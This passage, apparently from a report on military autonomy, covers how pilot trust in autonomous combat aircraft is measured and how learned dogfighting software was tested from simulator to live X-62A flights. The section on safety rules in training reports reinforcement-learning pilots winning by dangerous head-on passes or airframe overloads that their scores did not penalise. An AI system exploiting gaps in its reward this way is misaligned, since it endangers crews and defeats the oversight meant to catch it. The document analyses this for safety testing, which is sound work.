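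Over-trust: *P*_trust > *P*_man > *P*_auto

Under-trust: *P*_trust < *P*_man < *P*_auto

In the earlier example, a CCA identifies 90% of aircraft correctly and a pilot alone identifies 80%. If jamming cuts the CCA's accuracy to 60% and the pilot still estimates it at 85%, the pilot over-trusts the CCA, but a trust questionnaire would give the same score as before the jamming.

These definitions are useful but coarse. A pilot who believes that the 90% CCA is right 99% of the time satisfies neither inequality, because following it is still better than working alone. But this pilot expects one error per 100 identifications when the actual rate is ten, so will probably check too few identifications.

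The machine's true reliability is the hardest of the three numbers to obtain in flight. SoarTech planned to have a separate assessor estimate it from past performance in similar situations. This works in familiar conditions, but the machine has no record against a new kind of jamming. Researchers also need a way to convert between trust ratings and reliability before they can compare a rating of four out of five with a reliability of 90%. Pilots could instead give the percentage chance that each of the machine's decisions is right, and researchers could check over many decisions whether the machine was right about 80% of the time when pilots said 80%.

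### The live dogfights of 2022

The most realistic attempt to measure trust came from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began in 2019. According to DARPA's *ACE*, the programme aims in part to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict human trust". Calibrating trust and increasing it are compatible only while pilots trust the software too little.

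ACE's designers imagined a pilot who manages a wider battle from the cockpit while software flies the pilot's own aircraft in a dogfight. *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022) describes the resulting method, which divides the pilot's attention between the two jobs and measures how the workload is distributed. A pilot who trusts the software should focus on the wider battle, while one who doubts it will keep looking out of the window.

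Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, tried this in the air. Nine evaluation pilots took part in nine live scenarios. In each, they worked on a mission manager's task while monitoring an autonomous agent that directed their own aircraft against an opponent. The team recorded eye movements, workload and performance on the second task. It found three possible signs of trust that a computer could calculate during the flight:

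- how the pilot used the option to disengage the autonomy
- the cross-check ratio, which reflects how much the pilot checked on the autonomy
- the pilot's mental workload

The team used conventional questionnaires to validate these signs. This is encouraging, but it means the new measures inherit some of the questionnaires' weaknesses.

Disengagements are the easiest of the three to count. Javorsek, who managed ACE during its first phase, told Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations* that the programme recorded the time per disengagement, much as developers of self-driving cars report miles per disengagement. But self-driving cars cover millions of miles, while a dogfight is short. If a pilot would disengage the software in one fight out of 20 on average, the chance of seeing no disengagement in nine fights is 0.95⁹, or about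 63%. For a pilot who would disengage it twice as often, the chance is still 39%. Nine fights without a disengagement therefore do little to distinguish the two pilots.

Glances provide far more data, because a pilot may look up many times a minute. Aerospace Testing International reports that ACE compared the time evaluators spent looking outside with the time they spent on the battle task. If a pilot looks outside for 20 seconds in one minute and 40 in the next, the pilot's trust may have changed, or the opponent may have drawn more of the pilot's attention.

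#### A human hand on the controls

The University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory conducted ACE's trust flights in two-seat L-29 jet trainers. The software generated the commands and a safety pilot in the front seat carried them out by hand, so that it looked to the evaluator in the back seat as if the software was flying.

Having a safety pilot in front carry out the commands was a sensible way to study pilots' reactions without first certifying software to fly a jet. The evaluators also felt real g-forces, which no ordinary simulator can reproduce. But the arrangement weakens the result, because the evaluators knew the safety pilot could refuse a dangerous command and so had less at stake than they would in an autonomous jet. The safety pilot may also have smoothed out abrupt commands that would otherwise have alarmed them.

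Highland and colleagues measured trust but left sorting it into proper trust, over-trust and under-trust for later work, as the programme had planned. According to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*, the first phase was to measure and model pilots' trust, and the next step was to compare that trust with the software's abilities. The flights therefore suggest that a computer can detect when a pilot is relying on the software, but not whether the pilot should be.

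DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the Test Pilot School hosted a simulator event in January 2023 to examine how well pilots and software agents were aligned. DARPA planned to move closer to real autonomy later that year with trust-calibration flights in the X-62A, which needs no human to relay the software's commands.

### Directing the pilot's attention

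In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) went from measuring pilots' attention to influencing it. Pilots again did other combat tasks during live air combat manoeuvres, sometimes helped by a system designed to balance their attention between those tasks and monitoring the autonomy. The researchers measured gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust.

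The pilots performed better on their tasks, trusted the autonomy more and had a lower mental workload when the system was on. The study's abstract doesn't give the number of pilots or the size of these changes, so the result shows little more than their direction.

The better task performance is a benefit if the pilots also monitored the autonomy properly. The rise in trust is harder to interpret, because it is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the agent too little before. A display that indicated when pilots could safely look away might produce all three results and still make them slower to notice a fault. A stronger test would make the autonomy fail in some flights and compare how quickly pilots noticed with and without the system.

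The autonomy in these flights was also only "simulated to be in control" of the aircraft. The pilots' gaze and workload were real, but the experiment could not show how they would react to software that actually controlled the aircraft.

### One F-16 pilot and four CCAs

The simulator study by Scielzo and Lin came closer to the job of directing CCAs. Its 28 participants, half of them pilots, each flew up to four missions of no more than 15 minutes against enemy air defences. A confidence score above 80% for a radar source, shown on a tablet, counted as a recommendation to attack. In half the missions, some fishing boats turned hostile and the participants had to steer around them.

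The tablet also showed Hartzler's running rating, on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants could enter a number at any time, and after 45 seconds the scale blinked to remind them. In the analysis, entries counted more if participants made them soon after learning whether a decision was right.

In missions that began with good advice, participants trusted the system more, followed more of its recommendations and identified more of the sources correctly. So the running rating responds to how well a machine performs, at least when people quickly learn whether each decision was correct. In combat, a pilot may not find out for hours whether a target was a decoy, and would then have much less evidence on which to base a rating.

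#### Two trust scores, two answers

Participants also filled in a questionnaire after each mission. Its scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the running ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The two sets of scores therefore shared about a third of their variation, which suggests they measured related but different things.

The two trust measures also differed in how they related to performance. Higher questionnaire scores correlated with more accurate identification (0.41) and with following more of the advice (0.48). The running ratings had no statistically significant link with either. The paper's discussion nevertheless treats both measures as related to performance, which its results do not support.

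Even the correlation between questionnaire scores and accuracy does not show that trust improves performance. Good advice increases both people's trust in a system and the accuracy of their answers, so the two would rise together even if trust had no effect. To isolate the effect of trust, researchers would need to compare people who received equally good advice but trusted the system to different degrees.

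The pilots also reported a greater general readiness to trust technology than the other participants, averaging 3.96 out of 5 compared with 3.58. But they were about 17 years older on average, so the difference may not come from flying.

#### The missing body signals

Each participant wore a wristband to record heart activity and skin conductance. The simulator's metal shell interfered with the wristband's wireless signal, and the experimenters also made mistakes, so only the pilots' heart data was usable.

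Scielzo and Lin found very weak support for using heart rate to measure trust. They compared heart rates within 30 seconds of each report on a decision with heart rates during the rest of the mission. The difference was statistically significant but tiny, about a fourteenth of the normal spread in the readings. Even a trivial difference can look significant with thousands of readings that are not independent, and these were not, because a heart rate at one moment resembles the rate a second later. The reports also told people whether they had just attacked the right target, so any change might come from relief or annoyance.

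### The Army aviators who used what they did not trust

If trust guides behaviour, aviators who say they trust automation should use it more. Ranes and colleagues tested this with 17 active-duty US Army aviators, who averaged almost 2,200 flight hours. Each aviator did four tasks at once on a computer: watching system gauges, answering radio calls, keeping a cursor on a target and managing fuel-like resources. Automation was available for all four, and the aviators could switch it on themselves or accept a prompt that appeared when their performance slipped.

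Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes, two with automation set to be 70% reliable and two with automation set to 90%.

| Possible influence | What the study found |
|---|---|
| General readiness to trust automation | Predicted stated trust after a trial, but not use |
| Stated trust after a trial | Did not predict use |
| Reliability of 70% or 90% | Did not predict use |
| Type of job | Strongly affected whether aviators switched automation on unprompted |
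| Workload | Aviators with a higher workload accepted more prompts |

How often aviators chose to hand over a task depended heavily on the type of task. They handed over resource management in 59 of 68 cases and target tracking in 51, but radio calls in only 25 and gauge-watching in 24. Resource management and tracking need constant adjustment, so handing them over frees the operator's hands. Aviators who switched the automation on themselves tended to leave it on longer than those who accepted a prompt.

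Using the automation improved the aviators' scores by about one point for every additional ten percentage points of time they used it. Using it did not make the work feel easier, perhaps because they kept checking the automation.

The study gives strong reason not to rely on questionnaires alone to predict what pilots will do. But 17 people are too few to rule out a moderate link between trust and use. The stakes were also low, since the aviators risked only a few points by letting unreliable software manage an imaginary tank. A pilot who lets such software fly an aircraft 30 metres away could die.

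The aviators also may not have been wrong to treat the two reliability levels alike. The researchers set reliability by changing how fast and how precisely the automation responded, and the difference may have been hard to notice in five minutes. For someone doing four tasks at once, help that works 70% of the time may also be better than none. Pilots do seem to notice errors that are easier to see. In the simulation PsyPost described, 13 experienced fighter pilots monitored four CCAs at a time and could tell the unreliable aircraft from the reliable ones.

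### Two pilots with the same rating

Suppose two pilots each direct a CCA that makes a tactical decision every 30 seconds, or 120 an hour. Both rate their trust in the aircraft at four out of five. Pilot A checks half of the decisions, chosen at random, and Pilot B checks one in ten. A check takes five seconds and always reveals any mistake, which the pilot then corrects.

At first, 98% of the decisions are right. Then an enemy starts jamming the aircraft's sensors, and only 80% are right. Neither pilot knows this yet, so neither changes their rating or how often they check.

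| | Pilot A | Pilot B |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating | 4 out of 5 | 4 out of 5 |
| Time spent checking | 5 minutes an hour | 1 minute an hour |
| Mistakes missed at 98% reliability | 1.2 an hour | 2.2 an hour |
| Mistakes missed at 80% reliability | 12 an hour | 22 an hour |
| Average time to catch the first mistake after jamming begins | 5 minutes | 25 minutes |

Before the jamming, Pilot B may well have the better habit. If most mistakes are wasteful turns, spending four extra minutes an hour to catch about one more of them is not worthwhile when enemy fighters are nearby. Once reliability drops, the same four minutes would catch almost ten more mistakes, but Pilot B is likely to fly for a long time before noticing the change.

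This difference doesn't appear in the rating, and the glance rate alone isn't enough to tell which pilot is right. An observer who knows the rating, the glance rate and the CCA's reliability can see that both pilots should now check more. That observer could be a computer in the cockpit, provided it detects the jamming before the pilots do.

The example also makes the pilots' trust look more stable than it would be. After catching two mistakes in quick succession, Pilot A might check everything, and a trust measure taken then would correctly show a sharp fall.

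### Whether the cockpit should react to a trust reading

Several of these research teams hope to measure trust continuously and adjust the cockpit to correct it. The display might show a CCA's uncertainty more prominently to a pilot who seemed to trust it too much, or explain its plan to one who seemed to trust it too little.

Some evidence suggests that such cues help. Taylor cites an experiment by Okamura and Yamada in which people matched their trust to a machine's quality better when they received a cue. The cues appeared only when someone's trust seemed to need correcting, which keeps the display uncluttered.

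Taylor also describes cues that SoarTech tried in a virtual-reality cockpit for dogfights. Pilots liked an indicator of whether the software classed the aircraft as attacking, defending or neither, though some wanted to see it only when the aircraft was defending. A second cue gave the chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, which the team found difficult to calculate and pilots could use only if it was reliable. The software also revised its assessments several times a second, too fast for people to follow, so the display had to update more slowly. Software from different developers supplied different data, which would be a nuisance in a CCA fleet that swaps mission software often.

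A larger problem is that over-trust may be rare, so even a fairly good detector would mostly raise false alarms. Suppose a pilot over-trusts a CCA in three minutes of a 60-minute mission, and the detector classifies each minute correctly 80% of the time. On average, it would catch 2.4 of the three minutes of over-trust but also raise an alarm in 11.4 of the other 57. More than four in five warnings would be false, and pilots would probably learn to ignore them, as they did with early ground-collision warnings.

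A mistaken reading could do more harm if the system acted on it by hiding information. The computer might classify a pilot as distrustful for repeatedly checking a CCA because something looks odd. If the display then replaced raw sensor data with reassuring messages, it would weaken the pilot's best defence against a real fault. Changing the CCA's behaviour has similar risks. A CCA that automatically moved further from its lead fighter whenever the pilot looked away might be safer, but the unexpected movement could distract a pilot who was dealing with an enemy.

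Taylor points out that calibrating trust sometimes requires telling the user to trust the system less. A software supplier paid partly on the basis of operators' feedback would have little reason to build a display that gives such advice.

For now, it seems safer to base cockpit warnings on the CCA's condition and to use the pilot's gaze only to decide how insistent they should be. If a CCA's IFF equipment fails its check, every pilot should see the warning, whatever their trust score. If the pilot hasn't looked at it after five seconds, the cockpit can add a tone. Neither step requires guessing the pilot's state of mind. But an eye tracker can't show that the pilot has understood the warning, so the cockpit should also make the pilot acknowledge the IFF failure before it accepts permission to fire.

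## Testing learned pilots from simulator to live dogfight

Human pilots can calibrate their trust in a learned pilot only if someone has tested how well it flies. Engineers run these tests in stages, starting in a simulator and ending in the air against a crewed fighter. The fullest public example is DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which went from a simulator contest in 2020 to mock dogfights between real jets in 2023.

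### The order of the tests

The stages run roughly in order of danger, and each can expose faults that the earlier ones missed.

| Stage | What can go wrong | What stops the test |
|---|---|---|
| Training in simulation | The software finds a way to score well that would be dangerous in a real aircraft | The simulated fight ends at a set height, time or amount of damage |
| Checks against training rules | The software wins by breaking a rule that nobody included in its score | Engineers retrain it or add a limit before they let it fly |
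| Ground tests with real hardware | Commands arrive late or differ from those in the simulator | Engineers keep that version on the ground until they find the cause |
| Flight against a simulated opponent | The jet responds differently from its mathematical model | The safety pilot switches the software off |
| Flight against a real opponent | The two aircraft may collide | Either crew calls "knock it off", and the safety pilot takes control |

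Search (2025), in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, describes how ACE teams tested their software in stages. They first ran it in a fully simulated jet, then connected it to real flight hardware while a computer simulated the rest of the aircraft, before finally flying it. Planning took months and involved dozens of organisations. Training could take years, although one team from MIT and the Air Force had its software flying live within six months.

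### The simulator contest of 2020

DARPA began with the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest to test whether software could learn to dogfight. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulated arena around a freely available model of F-16 flight. Eight teams started work in September 2019 and met for a three-day final in August 2020.

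Most of the learning was by trial and error. APL's own software practised against stored copies of its earlier versions, and the program added a copy of the newest version whenever it won often enough. This range of opponents kept the software from learning to beat only one style of flying.

The simulator did not model individual bullets. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, explain that an aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a two-degree cone ahead of its nose and between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of *d* feet, the damage per second was

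(3,000 − *d*)/2,500

An aircraft lost if it took too much damage or flew below 1,000 feet. If neither had lost after five minutes, the fight was a draw.

Software from Heron Systems, a small company, beat Lockheed Martin's by 16 kills to 4 in the final. It then won 5–0 against an F-16 pilot who had graduated from the Air Force's course for F-16 weapons instructors. The pilot flew in a virtual-reality headset. Heron's software mostly won with accurate gun attacks as the two aircraft first met. In the last fight, the pilot survived those early passes by manoeuvring aggressively but still lost. Lockheed Martin's software also won 5–0 against a graduate of the same course.

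Fifty times a second, the simulator gave the software the opponent's exact position, velocity, attitude and rate of turn, even when the opponent was directly behind. It also gave the software the amount of damage the opponent could still take. APL designed the human's headset display to show matching information, which made the contest less lopsided. But a real fighter has no sensor that supplies all of this, and DeMay and colleagues list "perfect state information" among the contest's unrealistic features.

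Perfect data is especially valuable in a head-on attack. Two jets closing at 500 metres per second cross the whole firing zone, from 3,000 feet apart to 500, in about a second and a half. The software could correct its aim about 75 times in that period, using exact measurements each time.

The winning tactic would also have broken the 9,000-foot limit on frontal gun attacks in mock combat. That limit is three times the maximum distance at which the contest's guns did damage. A head-on pass in a simulator endangers nobody, so the software would not learn to avoid one unless its designers trained it to.

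### How safety rules enter training

One way to teach software a rule is to deduct points when it breaks the rule, as in Lockheed Martin's entry. The entry had three networks that could fly the aircraft and a fourth that chose between them ten times a second. One of the flying networks tried to get behind the opponent and stay there, while the other two focused on shooting.

All four networks lost points for flying too low. At a height of *h* feet, the penalty was

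−4 × [1 − 1/(1 + e^(−(*h* − 1,300)/20))]

| Height | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 1,400 feet | −0.03 |
| 1,300 feet | −2.00 |
| 1,200 feet | −3.97 |

The penalty reached almost its full size 200 feet above the altitude limit, below which an aircraft lost the fight. This gave the software a buffer, but the 13 versions that Pope and colleagues tested still lost 30 of their 3,900 evaluation fights by flying below the limit. The version that entered the final lost none of its 300 fights this way.

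The designers gave less attention to keeping the aircraft apart. Only the network that tried to stay behind its opponent lost points for coming too close, within roughly 800 feet. This penalty was meant to stop it from overshooting and giving up its position, not to prevent a collision. The shooting networks had no such penalty, although they earned little for shots from well inside 1,000 feet. They learned to attack from all sides, including head-on.

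Penalties of this kind discourage close passes but do not rule them out. If coming within 500 feet of the opponent loses 2 points and winning gains 10, software that maximises its average score will accept a pass closer than that whenever it raises the chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points. A penalty of 1,000 points would make such passes very rare, but the software might then learn to avoid the fight altogether.

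A rule that must never be broken therefore needs protection beyond the score. Engineers can reject any version of the pilot that breaks it in simulation and add a safety filter.

The ACE teams had to add one such limit before flying. Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme at the time, told reporters that the simulations at first had no rules against overloading the airframe, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Software trained without such rules could win with a turn that would damage a real jet. Col. James Valpiani, then head of the Test Pilot School, said that live flights began only once the software was routinely safe in simulation.

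### One network on two computers

Even a perfectly safe record in simulation may not carry over to an aircraft. For example, before its software had flown, Lockheed Martin's team found that the same network, given the same inputs, produced outputs that differed by about 0.000001 on two types of graphics processor. The team suspected that the processors rounded numbers differently but did not confirm this.

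An error that small should not matter in a single command. But the network gave 50 commands a second, and each one changed the simulated F-16's position before the network calculated the next. The two flights soon drifted apart, in some cases far enough to turn a win into a loss.

If the difference grows by 5% with every command, it will be about a million times larger after 283 commands, which take less than six seconds. In steady flight, a good controller would shrink the difference, but in a close fight, turning slightly later can put the aircraft on the other side of its opponent.

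The team trained the networks with inputs truncated to six decimal places and commands truncated to two, which removed most of the tiny differences. Truncation cannot remove them all, because two nearly equal numbers can still fall on either side of a cut-off.

Moving the software into a jet means changing computers again, and the real aircraft adds much larger differences. Gusts push it around, it gets lighter as it burns fuel, and its controls respond with small delays. A fight that ended safely in the simulator may therefore go differently in the air, even from the same starting position. Engineers can prepare for this by varying the aircraft model, starting positions and sensor errors during training, then checking that the software stays safe across the whole range. Pope and colleagues planned to add such variations before their software flew on real aircraft.

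### Preparing the X-62A

DARPA had planned to fly the software on small uncrewed aircraft before putting it in a full-size jet. The X-62A VISTA let it skip that stage, which DARPA says saved a year or more. A small drone can crash without injuring a pilot, but the X-62A flies like an F-16 and has a safety pilot who can take over.

The learned pilots controlled the stick, rudder and throttle, much as a person would. The F-16 is unstable without constant computer corrections, so even when a human flies it, the flight control computer works out how to move the control surfaces to produce the motion commanded with the stick. The computer still did this when the learned pilots flew.

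Johns Hopkins APL wrote the software that connected each developer's learned pilot to the aircraft. APL says it built simulated weapons, training rules and safety protocols into this software. Before the flights, the team monitored the safety and training rules in the software to find problems. Because every learned pilot had to use this software, the team could hold them all to the same rules.

None of the official accounts gives the minimum distance the team programmed. The team might well have chosen more than the usual 500 feet because the software was untried.

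### The first flights, December 2022

Learned pilots first flew the X-62A in December 2022. AFRL counts 12 flights from 1 to 16 December, shared between ACE and an AFRL programme. ACE's software fought at close range against computer-generated opponents, while AFRL's software fought a simulated enemy beyond visual range. Both kept the real jet inside its assigned airspace.

EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and APL each supplied different software for the ACE flights. The team tested the software from various starting positions, with simulated weapons. Hefron reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", without saying what they were.

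A simulated opponent cannot collide with anyone, and it makes failures easier to diagnose. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026), a small drone's learned controller had trouble intercepting a real aircraft, and the researchers could not tell whether the controller was at fault or the camera had lost the target. They replaced the target with a virtual one whose position they supplied, and the controller intercepted it.

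Those tests also exposed a gap in the simulator training. Each training run stopped when the drone reached its target, so the controller had no training in what to do next. In the air, the drone flew straight through the virtual target and kept going, and in three of six runs it then turned back hard to find the target again.

The AlphaDogfight simulator also ended each fight when one aircraft had taken too much damage. In a live mock dogfight, the "destroyed" jet is still flying, perhaps straight at the winner and only a second away, so someone has to make sure the software can also disengage.

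### The dogfights of September 2023

In September 2023, a learned pilot in the X-62A fought mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 over Edwards Air Force Base in California. The tests lasted a couple of weeks, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. DARPA disclosed them the following April in *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024).

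The base's own announcement, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software in less than a year. The X-62A flew defensive manoeuvres before offensive ones. This order was probably safer because the human attacker could control most of the distance between the jets while the X-62A defended.

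In the later, nose-to-nose fights, the aircraft came "as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour". The speed is almost certainly their closing speed, with each flying at about 600 miles per hour. Two thousand feet is four times the usual minimum for mock combat, but the jets would cover it in 1.1 seconds at that speed. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives the speed as Mach 2 and places all 21 flights before the dogfights, but the Edwards account is probably more reliable on both points.

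Engineers changed an average of almost 5,000 lines of code per flight. They sometimes revised the software within a day and loaded it from laptops beside the aircraft, or after takeoff. This let them correct faults quickly, but it makes the early flights weaker evidence about the software used in the last dogfight.

Officials would not say how often the learned pilot won, citing national security. The missing win rate matters little for judging the safety of friendly aircraft, because software can win every fight and still fly dangerously.

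### What the unused safety switch shows

In an official statement on the dogfights, Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to use the switch that disengages the software. According to Breaking Defense, DARPA said in a video that the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight. These norms presumably include the training rules, such as minimum separation, but the public reports do not list those rules.

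This is good evidence that a learned pilot can fight a crewed jet at close range without alarming experienced test pilots enough to make them stop it. The safety pilots never took over, so the clean record cannot be due to their interventions.

The programmed protections may, however, partly explain why the safety pilot did not need to use the switch. The ACE team had written safety algorithms for the learned pilot, and no official account gives the number of times they limited or changed its commands. Even if they had done so ten times in a fight, the safety pilot would have had no reason to intervene. The record therefore covers the learned pilot and its protections together, and the same network might have done worse without them.

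The human pilot in the opposing F-16 was also following the training rules and would have turned away from a dangerous pass, so some of the separation was the human's doing. In a real battle, a friendly pilot might not even see the uncrewed jet.

The team also chose how each fight began. Some started head-on and others with one aircraft at a disadvantage, but both crews knew where the other jet was and when the fight would start. There is no report of a third aircraft joining a fight. Staged fights between two aircraft do not create some of the hazards that matter most around a CCA, such as a fighter arriving unexpectedly from below or several jets in a formation turning at once.

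The learned pilot also did not have to find its opponent. According to Search, the X-62A's software received all the data it needed about the other aircraft directly, not from sensors. If that data had stopped, the software would have faced the same problem as a collision avoidance system that has lost its link.

Valpiani told reporters that there was no established way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning. The dogfights took place under experimental flight rules with a safety pilot aboard, but a CCA will have nobody aboard to use the switch.

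### From supplied data to real sensors

Copp (2024) reported in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* that Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A on 2 May 2024 while a learned pilot chased a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour. The flight was a strong public display of trust, but it added only one flight to the safety evidence.

Later tests gave learned pilots other tasks. In 2025, Lockheed Martin and students at the Test Pilot School flew software that had learned to evade missiles, in a project called Have Remy. First Lt. James Wang, who rode in the front seat, told Aerospace America that the flight was "extremely nauseating". An uncrewed jet could maneuver without regard for human comfort, but it would still have to stay within the airframe's limits.

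The students flew more than 100 test points, and Lockheed Martin says the software's behaviour carried over well from simulator to aircraft. *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* also reports that the company's engineers could recreate in simulation what the software had done in the air, then develop and test a correction within hours. Reproducing a known fault in the simulator lets engineers study it safely, but it does not show that the simulator would reveal a fault that has not yet occurred in flight.

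In April 2026, the school replaced supplied data with a real sensor. The X-62A carried an infrared pod that tracked a live T-38, a small jet trainer, and passed the track to a learned pilot, which steered towards an intercept position. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights, but not how many attempts failed.

An infrared sensor can lose a target against a background of similar temperature, and it generally measures direction much better than distance. The learned pilot therefore had poorer information than the exact positions provided in the 2020 contest. Tracking with the pod was still easier than it would be for a CCA's sensors in combat, because the crews knew which aircraft was the target.

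Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that the school ran a parallel project that month to test rules that keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by the user. The school also put an outside company's software on the jet. A human was flying when Singletary and colleagues tested their safety filter on the X-62A in 2024, so tests that combine safety rules with autonomous software provide important evidence that theirs could not.

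### Autonomous F-16s and the move beyond visual range

The X-62A is a single, heavily modified aircraft. To test more software, the Air Force and DARPA have converted six ordinary F-16s under the VENOM programme. DARPA (2026) announced in July that a learned pilot had flown one of them.

The conversion connects new equipment to the jet's flight controls and sensors without changing its core software. The pilot of a standard F-16 moves the throttle by hand, so engineers also had to add an automatic throttle. According to The Aviationist's *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (2026), the hardware should stop the software from flying the jet beyond its limits. The pilot can use a switch to change between human and software control, and can start or stop particular algorithms.

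Testing followed much the same order as in ACE. Simulations began in 2024, and months of ground tests covered the engines, the new equipment and the safety of the modified aircraft. *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (King, 2026) reports that human pilots flew the jets in June 2026 to check that they still worked properly. Software did not take control until July, so if the new throttle had failed in June, the learned pilot could not have been the cause.

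The work took longer than the Air Force had hoped. In the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations*, officials suggested a fully modified jet might be ready for testing within 18 months of the first aircraft's arrival. The first three arrived in April 2024, and flights began 26 months later.

The F-16C has only one seat, so one pilot has to monitor the software, watch for other aircraft and be ready to take over. Having a pilot aboard is safer than having nobody, but the test then depends heavily on that person's attention.

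DARPA will use these jets in its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, which moves from dogfights to fights between groups of aircraft beyond visual range. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reported that mock dogfights had become routine for such software by September 2026. AIR's learned pilots will have to cope with incomplete and uncertain information, and with conditions that gradually drift from those in training. Valpiani, by then a brigadier general managing AIR, said "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it.

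Longer distances between opponents reduce the risk that they will collide, but aircraft on the same side may still fly close together. Distance also makes it harder for a safety pilot to recognise a mistake. In a dogfight, the pilot can see the jet turning towards another aircraft, but forty kilometres from the target, the jet may be flying perfectly while its software prepares to attack a friendly aircraft. To stop the test in time, the pilot would need to see which track the software has chosen and why, or a ground controller would have to check that track against the aircraft's true identity.

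### Learned pilots on the Gripen E

Sweden has flown learned pilots on a current front-line fighter. On 3 November 2026, Saab announced that its in-house software had flown a Gripen E (Kolibowski, 2026, *Saab unveils AI agents for future fighters, tested aboard Gripen E*). *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the software controlled the jet in beyond-visual-range combat scenarios.

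Saab had already flown software from the German company Helsing (Sällström, 2026, *Saab har låtit egna AI-agenter flyga Gripen*). With its own version, Saab controls the whole process, from training to the aircraft's controls. This should make faults easier to trace than when one company builds the jet and another builds the learned pilot, as the US Air Force has chosen to do for some of its CCAs.

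Saab expects the technology to help human pilots make tactical decisions or to fly uncrewed aircraft beside crewed fighters. If the software only advises, a pilot may prevent harm by rejecting a poor suggestion. On an uncrewed aircraft, the software would act on its own decisions, so Saab would need much stronger evidence that it flies safely before using it there.

Sällström cites Swedish press reports that a new supercomputer should greatly speed up the software's development. Faster training will produce new versions sooner, but each will still need testing in a real aircraft, which will take as long as before.

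## How much evidence is enough

Each new version of a machine-learned pilot starts with no flight record of its own. Even a long record without accidents is weaker evidence of safety than most people expect.

### What a clean record proves

If software fails in a fraction *p* of independent trials, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To judge a clean record, statisticians usually find the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

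(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is about 3/*n* when *n* is large

After *n* trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as the 95% upper bound. At any higher rate, *n* trials would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For example, all 1,670 automatic pull-ups in the Auto GCAS tests succeeded, but the failure rate could still be as high as about one in 560.

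In 2016 the research organisation RAND applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Road crashes in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. The cars would have to drive that far without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Javorsek, the test commander who had managed the ACE programme, quoted RAND's figure in a 2022 presentation and asked how many hours the Air Force had.

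### The hours a fighter would need

If crewed fighters have two accidents that destroy an aircraft in every 100,000 flying hours, then to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, a CCA fleet would have to fly 150,000 hours without losing a jet. The crewed rate here is a round figure for illustration. For any other rate, the required hours are 3 divided by the number of such accidents per flying hour.

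Friendly pilots care more about collisions. If collisions make up a quarter of losses, as they roughly do for the F-16, the benchmark falls to 0.5 per 100,000 hours and the required flight time rises to 600,000 hours. The table assumes that each CCA flies 200 hours a year.

| What the fleet has to show | Hours without a failure | Time with 150 jets | Time with 500 jets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more losses than crewed fighters | 150,000 | 5 years | 1.5 years |
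| No more collisions than crewed fighters | 600,000 | 20 years | 6 years |

Safe aircraft can easily fail this test. A CCA as safe as the crewed fighter would average three accidents in 150,000 hours, so its chance of having none is 5%. A CCA would need to be about 13 times safer than the fighter to have an 80% chance of passing. One accident would be inconclusive, but it would raise the required total to about 237,000 hours.

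The Air Force cannot prove with flight data alone that a Collaborative Combat Aircraft is as safe as a crewed fighter before it buys the fleet, because it would need the fleet to collect enough data.

### Why test points are not random trials

The Guardrails safety filter succeeded at all 14 of its test points on the X-62A. By the exact binomial formula, that record is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 19% at 95% confidence. Even this figure assumes that the test points were independent and drawn at random from the conditions the filter will meet in service, which they were not.

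Engineers choose test points to learn as much as possible from each flight. A pilot who spends ten minutes trying to break through a fence tests the filter harder than months of ordinary patrols do, so the failure rate in service may be far below 19%. But engineers also leave out conditions they consider too dangerous or have not thought of, and the filter may fail more often in those.

All 14 trials also used the same aircraft and took place over five flights within two weeks. If success depended mostly on something that stayed the same during each flight, such as the weather or the loading of the jet, the team had closer to five independent trials than 14. Five successes in five trials are consistent with a failure rate as high as 45%.

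Flight records are also harder to interpret when the software changes between flights, as it did before the X-62A's dogfights. Combining those flights gives a useful record of the development team's work, but it doesn't give the failure rate of any one version of the software.

### Javorsek's proposal

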